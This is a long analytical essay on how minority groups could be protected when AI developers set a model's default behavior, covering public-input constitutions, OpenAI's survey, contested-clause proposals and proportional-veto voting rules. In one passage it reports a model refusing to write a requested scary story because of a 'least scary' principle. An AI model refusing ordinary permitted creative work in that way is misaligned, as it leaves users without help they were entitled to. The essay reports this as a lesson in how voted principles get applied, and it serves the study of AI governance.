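Kolt and colleagues, including Boeglin, describe three uses of law: a model can follow legal rules, reason with the methods judges use to interpret them, or draw on legal institutions as a blueprint. Minority shareholder protections belong to the third use. The group mentions shareholders' rights there in one sentence and leaves the adaptation to others. Boeglin notes one fuller attempt, a 2024 article in which Paul Weitzel examines alignment through theories of the corporation.

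The main attraction of law is that, in a democracy, it has the legitimacy of a public process, which a developer's rulebook lacks. But Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a lower bound, and for contested provisions that bound is very low. Killing animals for food is legal in most places, and the law rarely prescribes what anyone should say about it, so all 10 wordings would probably comply. An outvoted group may also have lost the same argument in the legislature, and following the law more closely would then make it lose again.

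### Rights that no vote can remove

A rival approach gives minorities certain rights before anybody votes. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes evaluating uses of AI in two stages. Reviewers would first exclude every option that violates a minimum set of rights, then compare the remaining options on performance and other criteria. The paper is conceptual and reports no tests, but constitutions have a similar structure, as does John Rawls's theory of justice, which puts equal basic liberties ahead of economic gains.

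Suppose the panel had an eleventh wording that called vegetarians mentally ill, and 60 people voted for it. It would win under majority rule, while the outcome of a class vote would depend on how someone drew the classes. A right not to be demeaned would exclude the wording even if only one vegetarian objected. That person wouldn't have to own shares, organize a group or prove a broken promise, so the same right could protect someone who had never used the model. Similarly, a job applicant could have a right to an explanation and an appeal when an employer's AI turns them down.

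But rights of this kind don't determine which of the original 10 wordings to use, because a person has no obvious right to have a model agree with them. If a developer expanded the list enough to settle such questions, people would disagree about the list instead, and whoever wrote it would have decided the dispute in advance. Ahn sensibly requires an independent justification for the minimum rights, but someone must still judge it.

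Chander's thought experiment also suggests that a promise of equal treatment can leave a group exposed if nobody examines who holds the power. A developer could honor every right on a short list and still side with the same majority on every remaining question. Fixed rights can prevent the worst outcomes, but people who lose on the questions those rights leave open would still need some say in the decision.

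### Five conditions for using the company model

Minority shareholder protections developed among people who usually had similar interests, had chosen to join, bore most of the consequences themselves, could be compensated for losses with money and could go to court. None of these conditions holds perfectly even in companies. How far each one holds for a behavior specification depends on the clause and on who is complaining.

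Most shareholders share an interest in a higher share price, which gives a judge or committee a common standard to apply. People have no such shared interest in contested provisions, by definition, but they may have one in clauses on hidden advertising, security and notice of changes. The Israeli and Indian evidence on minority approval is relevant to those clauses.

Appraisal depends most heavily on losses being payable in money, a condition that objections of principle don't meet. When money can't make up for a loss, the part of the company model that remains is protective devices such as supermajority votes. In *Paramount v. QVC* (1993), a merger would have put public shareholders under a controlling shareholder for the first time. As Chander recounts, the court said they should receive a premium for their lost power, but it also recognized that the deal could have included such devices.

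Courts often tell shareholders that they could have bargained for better terms, as the Delaware court did in *Nixon*. This reasoning assumes that membership is voluntary. A subscriber can at least choose another model, but employees and job applicants usually can't. It is unfair to tell people without that choice that they should have struck a better bargain, and protections that rest on promises do little for them.

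When shareholders approve a merger, they bear much of the gain or loss themselves, and other laws deal with harms to outsiders, such as pollution or layoffs. But most of the harm from what a model's users choose can fall on other people. If 100 employers vote on how strictly a screening tool should treat gaps in an applicant's work history, and all choose the harshest setting, thousands of applicants may suffer. Neither a class vote nor majority-of-the-minority approval would change the result, because no employer is in the minority. Protecting the minority inside a group helps outsiders only by accident, so outsiders need representatives in the decision or rights that apply whatever the group decides.

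**A court that can enforce.** Judges created most of the protections for American shareholders. They could do this because shareholders had standing to sue and companies had to hand over their records. For a behavior specification, a court might enforce a contract with a business customer, and consumer law may apply to a developer that misleads people about its product, but neither gives a judge authority to review whether a moral default is fair. Unlike the other conditions, this is one a developer can partly meet itself, by agreeing to obey an independent complaints body. But such a body can enforce only the rights the developer has agreed to give, so people outside the company would first need a way to influence what those rights are.

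## Public input into model rules, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, AI developers have tried several ways of giving outsiders influence over model rules, usually by questioning about 1,000 people at a time. The first large experiment used a method of counting votes that closely resembles a class vote.

### A constitution by 1,002 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, let members of the public write a constitution for a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues believe this produced the first language model trained on principles the public chose together. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, though its tools could not match them by race.

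The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about and discussed generative AI, because pilot runs without this filter had attracted spam. They assumed the filter would not distort the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the filter excluded people who had never come across generative AI, even though it may affect some of them, like the job applicant.

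Participants used Polis, a platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. Each person had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and proposals that a constitution could not put into effect, which left 275 statements. They rejected, for example, a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity.

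Software then grouped people with similar opinions. It treated each person's votes as a list of numbers and used a statistical technique, principal components analysis, to place people who voted alike close together on a flat map. A second technique, k-means clustering, divided the map into groups around central points. In this experiment it produced two groups.

### Agreement across groups

Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by group-aware consensus (GAC), a measure that multiplies together the support in each group. For a statement *s* and *k* groups,

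GAC(*s*) = *p*₁(*s*) × *p*₂(*s*) × … × *p*ₖ(*s*)

where *p*ᵢ(*s*) is the estimated probability that a random member of group *i* agrees with *s*. The score is 1 if everybody agrees and 0 if any one group rejects the statement entirely.

Suppose the 100-person panel votes on the statement "The default should be wording 5", and the software puts the blocs of 60 and 15 in one group and the bloc of 25 in the other. Members of a bloc rank the wordings the same way, but some are more willing than others to accept a second-best wording. If 70 of the 75 people in the first group and 15 of the 25 in the second agree, the score is 0.93 × 0.60, or 0.56. In Anthropic's experiment, a statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution, so wording 5 would have failed even though 85% of the panel accepted it.

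At that cut-off, seven members of the bloc of 25 could keep out a statement that everyone else supported, because support within the bloc would be 18 out of 25, or 0.72. The same would be true under Britain's 75% rule for class votes.

The formula has an advantage over a class vote because people's own votes determine the groups, so a developer can't draw them to split the minority. But a small bloc can be outvoted inside a larger group. Suppose the blocs of 60 and 25 agree with the statement "The answer should take a clear side", and all 15 people in the middle object. The 15 are grouped with the 60, so support in their group is 60 out of 75, the score is 0.80, and the statement passes. Just seven dissenters in the other group would have lowered the score more, to 0.72. If the software had found three groups instead of two, the objections of the 15 would have made the score zero.

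Nobody could have relied in advance on the cut-off for including public statements. Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, mainly because a text of similar size was more likely to work in training. A target of 150 ideas would have included statements with weaker support.

The method differs most from a class vote when a proposal fails. The old rule stays in force when a class of shareholders rejects an amendment, but when a statement failed in this experiment, the constitution had no rule on the subject. The two groups disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, and about whether it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, so the researchers left out both statements. The model still has to answer questions on which these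 values conflict, and its answers then depend on its earlier training and whichever other principles apply. The method protects minorities from contested provisions mostly by leaving those provisions out, so the developer's other choices determine how the model handles the dispute.

### What the public's version changed

The public's finished constitution had 75 principles, and about half of its concepts also appeared in Anthropic's. It put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behavior than forbade bad behavior. Four of Anthropic's principles concerned people from non-Western cultures or poorer countries. None of the public's principles mentioned them, although the researchers had put a statement about respecting non-Western perspectives to the voters, who were all in the United States.

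The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They scored almost identically on general knowledge (72.3% for the public's version and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Both models reflected liberal opinion better than conservative opinion, and public input did not measurably change this.

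One principle, to prefer the "least scary" response, had an effect its supporters may not have expected. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model with this principle refused, while the other model told one. People who agreed that an AI shouldn't be scary may have been thinking of threats rather than ghost stories. They had voted on the principles without seeing examples of how a model would apply them.

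Judges face the same difficulty. Caputo (2026) points out in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that several readings of a rule can fit the earlier cases equally well, so a judge has to choose among them by appealing to values such as justice. Broad support for an abstract principle can therefore postpone disagreement until someone applies the principle, when the people who voted for it are no longer present. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that participants might agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. They also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

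### OpenAI asks about answers instead of rules

OpenAI began funding experiments in public input in May 2023, and its Collective Alignment team grew out of that grant program, according to OODA Loop. Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* describes one of the funded experiments, which asked 500 Americans about divisive subjects, such as how a chatbot should respond to someone who wants advice about an abortion. Participants voted on which of the values behind people's answers were wisest. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) reports that 89% of them considered the result fair, even if their own value had not won. This is encouraging evidence that people can accept losing such a vote, but participants were judging a trial and might be less generous about a model they had to use every day.

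OpenAI had also begun pilot studies with around 1,000 people by February 2025, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Its main survey followed that August. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes more than 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English.

Each participant received 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer is a matter of opinion, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. The participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time.

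That average reveals little about minorities. If 85 of 100 people agreed with the ranking 88% of the time and the other 15 only 35% of the time, the average would be 80%. The figure also depends on how GPT-5 Thinking interprets the Model Spec, and OpenAI concedes that another model might interpret it differently.

Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. To turn the disagreements into proposed amendments, OpenAI had a researcher read the responses and draft changes. Separately, it had a reasoning model draft changes and test which ones would bring the Model Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally but did not ask the participants whether the final versions matched what they had meant.

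OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces one adopted change. The Model Spec already allowed general persuasive political content, provided that it didn't manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics. The new wording explains that this covers content for a broad audience on any political subject, including a specific politician or party. OpenAI set aside two other proposals:

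- **Tailored political content.** Many participants wanted the model to write more of it. OpenAI declined because of the risk that somebody would use the model to target voters individually on a large scale.
- **Erotica for consenting adults.** A large share of participants supported this, and OpenAI had previously intended to allow it. The company postponed the change until it had done more research and built better safeguards.

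The first refusal was reasonable because participants saw one conversation at a time, so nothing in their task would have made them think about a million tailored messages. But both refusals went against common survey opinions, which shows that the developer remained the controller. LLMBase observes that organizations can more easily adopt public input that matches their existing values. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in the chain of command. The public therefore has the least influence over the hard rules, which users can't escape by changing a setting.

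A minority's objection had even less chance of changing the rules, because OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared. OpenAI acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone and suggests that future work could create several defaults for people with different values.

The next studies examined why people disagreed. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that pairs contested prompts with the criteria people use to judge the answers. On the panel, such criteria could separate people who reject wording 1 because they think killing animals is wrong from people who only find it badly written. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026), from Duke University, proposes a method for drawing up constitutions from people's reasons and values. Both approaches give a dissenting group a better account of its case, but neither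 by itself obliges a developer to respond.

### Keeping the losing side's wording

A proposal from the University of Southern Denmark would put the dissent into the constitution itself. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, have in mind national, open-source models, with Denmark as their example. Citizens could propose provisions at any time, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide on them. The committee would give each provision one of three labels:

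- **Settled.** Deliberation has produced a text to which nobody has a serious objection. Basic rights and hard constraints count as settled from the start.
- **Contested.** People still disagree in good faith. The constitution contains a primary wording and one or more minority wordings, and records who proposed each of them and why.
- **Underdetermined.** The constitution deliberately leaves the question open, for example because the answer depends on which country's law applies.

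Anyone can ask the committee to mark a provision as contested, but they must show that the disagreement persists after informed discussion, is shared by a constituency and not just by individuals, and concerns values rather than facts that evidence could settle. The committee reviews contested provisions at regular intervals. It can restore the settled label if the disagreement has faded, or make a minority wording the primary one.

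The same people would draft all the wordings, because a minority text written by different people might be systematically worse. This is a sensible precaution, since stating the losing argument weakly can harm it more than leaving it out.

On the panel, wording 1 would be the primary text, wording 5 the minority text of the bloc of 15, and wording 10 the minority text of the bloc of 25. Beltoft and colleagues leave the model's behavior to those who train and deploy it. The model could present all three views, use wording 1 unless a deployment required another, or refer the question to a human. Presenting all three would give the minority a hearing in every conversation, while defaulting to wording 1 might give it almost nothing if nobody deploys the model with wording 10.

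The second criterion could also exclude the bloc of 25. Beltoft and colleagues want contested status for disagreements that follow social position. If the 25 belong to a religious community that forbids meat, they are clearly a constituency, but if they are strangers who were each convinced by the same argument, the committee could treat them as individuals, even though their objection is just as serious.

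A written record still gives a later committee a finished text to adopt, much as a court can adopt an earlier dissenting opinion. It also lets an outsider check whether the same constituency is always in the minority, which is close to the test Chander's essay suggests for deciding which minorities need protection.

### A committee with 25 developers

An open process is vulnerable to sabotage, so Beltoft and colleagues tested theirs in a computer simulation. The simulation has 1,000 citizens, some of them hostile, and a committee of 50. Developers hold 25 of the seats, and citizens drawn at random hold the rest. In each of 100 rounds, the citizens make 20 proposals, which the program labels harmful or harmless, and the committee can handle up to 20 items. Honest committee members judge a proposal correctly 85% of the time, while hostile members vote for a harmful proposal 95% of the time.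 A run succeeds if at least 90% of the adopted provisions are harmless, and the process counts as robust if at least 95% of runs succeed.

When the hostile citizens proposed harmful provisions, the process was robust until they made up more than 55% of the population. When they instead flooded the committee with false claims that provisions were contested, the process was robust up to 80%. But under the second attack the committee granted an average of only 46% of genuine claims across all hostility levels tested, compared with 83% under the first, mostly because the rest were stuck in the queue. Even with no hostile citizens, an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end. A minority's right to have its wording recorded would therefore depend partly on how many cases the committee can hear.

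Much of the robustness comes from assuming that all the developers are honest. If every citizen on the committee were hostile, a harmful proposal would get an average of 0.95 × 25 votes from them and 0.15 × 25 from developers who misjudge it. The total is 27.5, only just over the 25 it needs. But 25 hostile developers would also get a harmful proposal through with an average of 27.5 votes, even if every citizen on the committee were honest.

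Giving developers 75% of the seats made the simulated process almost immune to hostile citizens, though Beltoft and colleagues concede that it leaves citizens with less real power. Minority shareholder law deals with the opposite danger, a controller who proposes something harmful. For example, a developer with 75% of the seats could pass a self-serving clause without any citizen's vote.

The simulation has other limits. Its hostile citizens do not coordinate, and the researchers chose the probabilities themselves. It treats every proposal as either harmful or harmless, but informed people disagree about whether a contested provision does harm. It also has no separate constituencies, so it cannot show whether a group like the bloc of 25 would get its wording into the text. Nobody has yet tried the full process with real citizens and a real model.

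### What the losing side could do next

The exercises differ in what they offer people who have lost.

| | Block the result | Delay it | Get reasons | Be recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | During the vote, but not afterward | No | Only an account of the general method | Anonymous votes in a public dataset |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | No | No | Yes, for the main proposals it declined | Responses in a public dataset |
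| Living constitutions (proposed) | No | No | Yes, every provision needs a justification | Yes, in the constitution itself |

The lack of a power to delay is notable because one would be easy to provide. British law lets 15% of a class of shareholders suspend a change to their rights. A developer could similarly promise to hold back a new default for a month if 15% of a panel asked for an independent review. Someone would then have to answer the objectors before the change took effect.

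Beltoft and colleagues borrow a distinction from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which separates real power from tokenism, her term for consultations that those in charge are free to ignore. The researchers place their own citizens' suggestions at about the level of tokenism, because only the committee can turn a suggestion into a rule. OpenAI's survey belongs there too. Anthropic's experiment gave participants more power over the text, but only for one experimental model.

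### How training can undo a concession

A group that wins a change to a model's written rules can still lose it before the model reaches users. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) divide the development of an AI system into a series of decisions and argue that the public needs a say in each. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

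Suppose the bloc of 25 wins a clause saying that the default answer must present the case against killing animals as fully as the case for it. The developer could undermine the clause at several later steps without meaning to:

1. **Data.** The model learns arguments from the text that the developer collects. If this contains many crude versions of the bloc's argument and few good ones, the model will tend to present it crudely.
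2. **Labeling.** Graders have to decide what "as fully" means. Suppose a quarter of them read it as the bloc does, and the developer goes by the majority of three graders. The bloc's reading will then prevail for only about 16% of answers.
3. **Objectives.** The developer decides how much each goal counts. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for user satisfaction and 0.2 for following the clause, and a second scores 0.8 and 1.0. If the clause has a weight of 10%, the first answer wins by 0.83 to 0.82. At 20%, the second wins by 0.84 to 0.76.
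4. **Fine-tuning.** The clause has little effect if few of the training prompts concern animals. Huang and colleagues used the same set of prompts for both of their models and later thought that prompts chosen to fit the public's principles might have worked better.
5. **Evaluation.** If 10 of 1,000 test questions are about animals, a model that fails all 10 can still score 99% and go on sale.
6. **Use.** After release, the developer can add instructions or change which sources the model consults. Grok's searches for Musk's posts affected its answers in this way.

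The most useful decision for job applicants comes before a system for screening applications is developed. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that the people affected could help set a binding limit on bias at that stage and agree to the system only if it meets the limit.

They also describe a way to test whether public input has any effect. A tester would give the system the same question with and without the preferences of the people affected, then compare the answers. The process has failed any group that would have been better off saying nothing. If the answers never change, the system may satisfy a formal rule of equal treatment by ignoring everyone. To use this test on a clause, the bloc of 25 would need the developer to train a version of the model without that clause, as Huang and colleagues did with an entire constitution.

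A further test applies to many decisions together. Under one idea of fairness that Bachmann and colleagues discuss, a group should be able to influence at least as large a share of decisions as its share of the people affected. If the panel votes on 20 questions, the bloc of 25 should therefore be able to influence at least five. Under majority rule, it would influence none.

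## Voting rules that give minorities a proportional veto, 1981 to 2026

The bloc of 25 would have some influence over the panel's questions if people could strike options off the list. The economist Dennis Mueller proposed a voting rule of this kind in 1978. Each member of a group makes one proposal, the status quo is added to the list, and the members take turns deleting the option they like least until one is left. No member ends up with their last choice, but the order of turns can change the result, and the list must have exactly one more option than the group has members. In 1981 Hervé Moulin extended the idea to groups of voters and to lists of any length (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020, *Computing the proportional veto core*).

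They give an example with 100 people and three options. Sixty people rank them *a*, *b*, *c*, and the other 40 rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. A majority vote selects *a*, the first choice of 60 people and the last choice of 40. If the options are candidates for president, there is a good case for *a*, because 60% of the public would constantly challenge *b*. But if they are meeting times, *b* is better, because *a* leaves the hall half empty. A model's default answer is probably more like a meeting time, since the developer wants people from every bloc to keep using the model.

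### How many options a group can exclude

Peters (2023), in *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion*, states Moulin's aim simply: a given fraction of the voters should be able to veto the same fraction of the options. With *m* options and *n* voters, a group of *s* people can exclude

*v*(*s*) = ⌈*ms*/*n*⌉ − 1

options, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. On the 100-person panel with 10 wordings, the bloc of 60 gets 6 − 1 = 5 vetoes. The bloc of 25 gets 2.5, rounded up to 3, minus 1, which is 2. The bloc of 15 gets 1.

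The formula subtracts one because an exactly proportional veto could rule out every option. If any 10 people could exclude a wording, ten groups of 10 with different last choices would exclude all 10 wordings. So a group needs at least 11 people to exclude a wording.

A group of voters blocks an option if it has enough vetoes to leave only options that every member prefers to the blocked one. The proportional veto core is the set of options that no group blocks. A group's members must agree on which options are better, because otherwise groups could block every option. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) gives an example in which one voter ranks three options *a*, *b*, *c* and another ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*. Each voter alone can block their last choice. If the two could also block *b* together merely because each prefers some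 other option, no option would remain.

### The panel votes again

The bloc of 15 wants a wording as close as possible to wording 5. These rankings break ties, such as the one between wordings 4 and 6, in favor of the lower number.

| Bloc | Ranking, best to worst | Vetoes | What it excludes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 5 | Wordings 6 to 10 |
| 25 people | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 2 | Wordings 1 and 2 |
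| 15 people | 5, 4, 6, 3, 7, 2, 8, 1, 9, 10 | 1 | Wording 10 |

Wordings 3, 4 and 5 are left, but blocs can also combine. The blocs of 25 and 15 together have three vetoes. To block wording 3, they would need seven wordings that both prefer to it, but both prefer only wordings 4, 5 and 6. The blocs of 60 and 15 together have seven vetoes and need only three such wordings, but both prefer no wording to 3, 4 or 5. The blocs of 60 and 25 disagree about every pair of wordings, so they cannot block any together. Neither can the whole panel, which can block a wording only if everyone ranks it below some other. The core is therefore wordings 3, 4 and 5.

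In a plurality vote, where the wording with the most first choices wins, wording 1 gets 60 votes, wording 10 gets 25 and wording 5 gets 15. Wording 1, the majority's favorite, wins but isn't in the core. The bloc of 25 can only avoid its two worst outcomes and doesn't get anything close to its favorite.

### Choosing one of the survivors

Ianovski and Kondratev's method for picking a winner from the core treats all voters equally and doesn't require them to act in a set order. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) describes a version called simultaneous veto. On the panel, each wording starts with 100 points, and each person removes one point a minute from their least favorite remaining wording. When a wording has no points left, it drops out, and the people who were removing its points move on to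 their least favorite of the rest.

| Minute | Bloc of 60 attacks | Bloc of 25 attacks | Bloc of 15 attacks | Drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.33 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.33 to 2.67 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2.67 to 3.50 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.50 to 4.17 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 4.17 to 5.83 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 5.83 to 6.25 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6.25 to 7.50 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 7.50 to 8.75 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
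| 8.75 to 9.17 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 9.17 to 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4, the winner |

Wording 4 lasts longest and wins. It is three steps from wording 1, the favorite of the bloc of 60. But it is six steps from the favorite of the bloc of 25, where wording 1 is nine, and one step from the favorite of the bloc of 15, where wording 1 is four. The core and the winner stay the same if the bloc of 15's ties are broken the other way.

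The procedure also shows why the core is never empty. Suppose wording 2, which the group of 25 blocks, lasted until the end. While it remained, those 25 people would attack only wordings 1 and 2. They would remove 250 points in 10 minutes, but the two wordings have only 200, so wording 2 must drop out early. The same is true of any option that a group blocks, because the options its members attack have too few points to last, so the option that survives to the end must be in the core.

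### Nobody has to draw the classes

A class vote protects a minority only if someone has put its members in the same class. The veto core gives the same protection to every possible group of voters, so the developer doesn't need to define classes. Dividing the panel into paying and nonpaying users, or into residents of two countries, wouldn't change the result. Members of the majority also can't capture the minority's veto by joining its class, because their rankings determine which groups they can help.

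The 100 people could form more than 10³⁰ groups, which is too many to check one by one. Ianovski and Kondratev found a method that checks each option instead, and the time per check grows roughly with the cube of the number of voters or options, whichever is larger. The 25 could be members of one religion or strangers to each other. They don't have to explain their objection or prove that it comes from a recognized community, as the Danish proposal for contested clauses would require.

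A group can veto an option that all its members rank last, but groups seldom agree perfectly on a longer list of worst options. In *k-ApprovalVeto*, Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025) acknowledge this weakness in their own measure of minority protection, which covers only groups whose members all put the same options at the bottom. If five of the bloc of 25 ranked wording 3 last, the other 20 would have only one veto to use as a group.

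### When a language model can write endless options

A developer could generate thousands of wordings, too many for any panel to rank. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) extends the veto core to this case. The paper starts from the Habermas machine, a system described in *Science* in 2024 that turns a group's opinions into draft statements and chooses among them with the Schulze voting rule. Schulze favors majorities, so even a slight majority can override everyone else.

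In their version, a process such as a language model produces statements at random, and a group's veto covers a share of what the process would produce. A group *T* blocks a statement if its members all prefer a set of statements *S* to it, and

probability of *S* > 1 − |*T*|/*n* + ε

where ε is a small allowance for error. Without the allowance, 30% of the voters could block a statement if they all preferred more than 70% of the possible output to it. With ε = 0.05, they would have to prefer more than 75%. Some allowance is necessary because an endless list may always contain something that everyone likes better, in which case no statement survives.

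Their procedure is simple:

1. Generate a large batch of statements.
2. Pick a voter at random and ask which remaining statement they like least.
3. Delete it, and repeat with another random voter until one statement is left.

The number of statements and the number of questions both grow roughly with 1/ε², and Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. By their formula, a 95% chance of success with ε = 0.1 requires about 10,800 statements and as many questions. A batch of 30 would probably contain a suitable statement, but the voters' answers might not be enough to identify it. These numbers don't depend on the population's size, so a population of a million users requires no more questions than a population of 10,000.

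The questions are hard to answer, though, because nobody can pick the worst of 10,800 statements at a glance. A voter could compare them two at a time, but the whole procedure would then take about 58 million comparisons. In practice, a developer would have to accept a weaker guarantee or use a model to predict people's answers.

Chooi and colleagues' experiments did the latter with gpt-5-mini. For each of six political topics, it wrote statements for 100 invented people and ranked them as those people might. Each voting rule saw only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. The researchers then calculated the smallest ε at which no group in the full population would block the chosen statement, so a lower number means better common ground. On abortion, the averages were:

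| Method | Average ε |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous veto | 0.0008 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 |
| A statement chosen at random | 0.0609 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 |

Plurality did worse than a random choice on all six topics. The result is encouraging for small samples, since the experiment used 20 voters, far fewer than the theory requires. But it tested the rules on political disagreement simulated by a model, and real people may be less predictable.

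The researchers also had a GPT model write a compromise itself, and it did fairly well for the mixed population. When all the invented voters were conservatives and the model was given only the topic, abortion, its average ε rose to 0.2775, worse than the 0.1751 for a random statement. Adding descriptions of the voters lowered it to 0.1065, still far above the 0.0013 for simultaneous veto. A developer that has its own model write the compromise could fail the groups whose views the model represents worst.

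### A veto over a whole set of clauses

A behavior specification has many clauses, and users have to live with all of them. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) extends the core to decisions of this kind. Its example is a university department that adopts 10 binding guidelines for supervising PhD students. Liking some of the guidelines does little for a group that strongly objects to most of the others, so the paper's rule limits how many disliked guidelines a group must accept.

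Suppose a department must adopt two of five guidelines, and a majority prefers both *y*₁ and *y*₂ to both *x*₁ and *x*₂. The majority can insist that the final pair leave out at least one of the *x* guidelines. A suitable set always exists, and the department can find one by choosing a guideline with a rule such as simultaneous veto, removing it from the list and repeating. But Aziz and colleagues prove that if a widely held assumption in computer science is true, no fast method can check whether a given set is suitable in every large election. An outsider auditing a developer's clauses should therefore ask for the rankings and the procedure as well as the result.

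### What the protection costs everyone else

Vetoes can push a group toward an option that is worse for its members overall. Researchers measure this loss by modeling voters and options as points in space, with each voter ranking nearer options higher. The voting rule uses only the rankings, not the distances. Its distortion is the largest possible ratio of the voters' total distance from the winner to their total distance from the best option. No rule that chooses the winner without randomness can guarantee a distortion below 3.

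Kizilkaya and Kempe analyze a family of rules that trade off low distortion against minority protection. Each voter gives one point to each of their *k* favorite options. Each voter then casts *k* vetoes, one at a time, against their lowest-ranked remaining option. A veto removes a point, and an option that has no points when a veto reaches it drops out. With *k* = 1, the rule achieves the best possible distortion of 3. With *k* = *m*, the number of options, its possible winners are exactly the proportional veto core. In between, the distortion is 2 × min(*k* + 1, *m*) − 1.

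| *k* | Distortion with 10 options | Group size that can always exclude its shared last choice | Possible winners on the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | More than half | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | More than a third | 1, 2 |
| 3 | 7 | More than a quarter | 2, 3 |
| 5 | 11 | More than a sixth | 3, 4 |
| 10 | 19 | More than a tenth | 3, 4, 5 |

The distortion of 19 is the worst case over every possible election. If everyone minds each step equally, wording 4 has a total loss of 345 on the panel, 21% more than the 285 for wording 1. If the outvoted people mind each step twice as much as the others do, the totals are 510 and 570, so the veto improves the result. A developer choosing *k* can't tell from the ranking alone which of these is true, so they have to judge how much the outvoted people are likely to care.

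If Kizilkaya and Kempe count only the distance to the worst-off voter, the distortion is 3 for every *k*, so this measure doesn't reflect the extra protection. They leave open whether another rule could protect minorities as well with a smaller trade-off. At *k* = 1, the rule may declare a tie between two options even when everyone prefers one of them. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) fixes this by giving every option a tiny extra weight, without raising the distortion.

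### When no option is acceptable

The veto core is never empty, but the only option in it may be one that every voter finds unacceptable. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this happens even though each of the other options is acceptable to all but one voter. The example has more options than voters, so each voter can exclude one option without anyone else's support, and together they exclude every option except the one they all reject.

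Dong and colleagues ask instead which options a society should consent to at all. The answer may be several or none. Voters rank the options and say which ones they accept, and nobody can help block an option they accept. An option can fail because too few people accept it, because it harms a minority disproportionately, or because a clearly better one exists.

Their preferred rule for the first two reasons is the approval-weighted veto core. A group blocks an option that all its members reject if

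group size ÷ number of people who accept the option > 1 − share of options that every member prefers to it

An option fails if fewer than half the voters accept it. Suppose the bloc of 60 accepts wordings 1 to 4, the bloc of 25 accepts 5 to 10, and the bloc of 15 accepts 3 to 7. Seventy-five people accept wording 3, but the other 25 all prefer seven of the 10 wordings to it. Since 25/75 is greater than 0.3, they block it. They prefer only six wordings to wording 4, and 25/75 is less than 0.4, so wording 4 passes, and no other wording does.

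If the bloc of 60 accepted only wordings 1 to 3, nothing would pass, and the developer would need a fallback for when users asked the model about killing animals. The choice of fallback could decide the dispute. If the old default stays in force, anyone who likes it has a reason to reject everything else, as a shareholder with a class vote does. A neutral fallback, such as setting out the main views without choosing one, would give them less reason to refuse, though people may disagree about whether it is neutral.

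Dong and colleagues also tested their rules on OpenAI's CoVal data, using 319 cases in which people had ranked four AI answers to an ethical question and could mark any as unacceptable. In 50 cases, a simple majority threshold allowed an answer that a minority should have been able to block. In 52 cases, a version of the veto core without approval weighting allowed an answer that fewer than half accepted. The approval-weighted rule made neither mistake. This test is more relevant to developers than the experiment with invented voters because real people judged real answers, but the study assumes that everyone answered honestly.

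### Whoever writes the list has power

With only two options, the proportional veto is the same as majority rule, because a group needs more than half the votes to exclude one. The bloc of 25 can veto an option only when the list has at least five, and the bloc of 15 only when it has at least seven. A developer that asks the panel to choose between wording 1 and wording 5 removes both blocs' protection while appearing to follow the rule. By contrast, when a company merger needed every shareholder's consent, a single holdout was most powerful because the only choice was yes or no.

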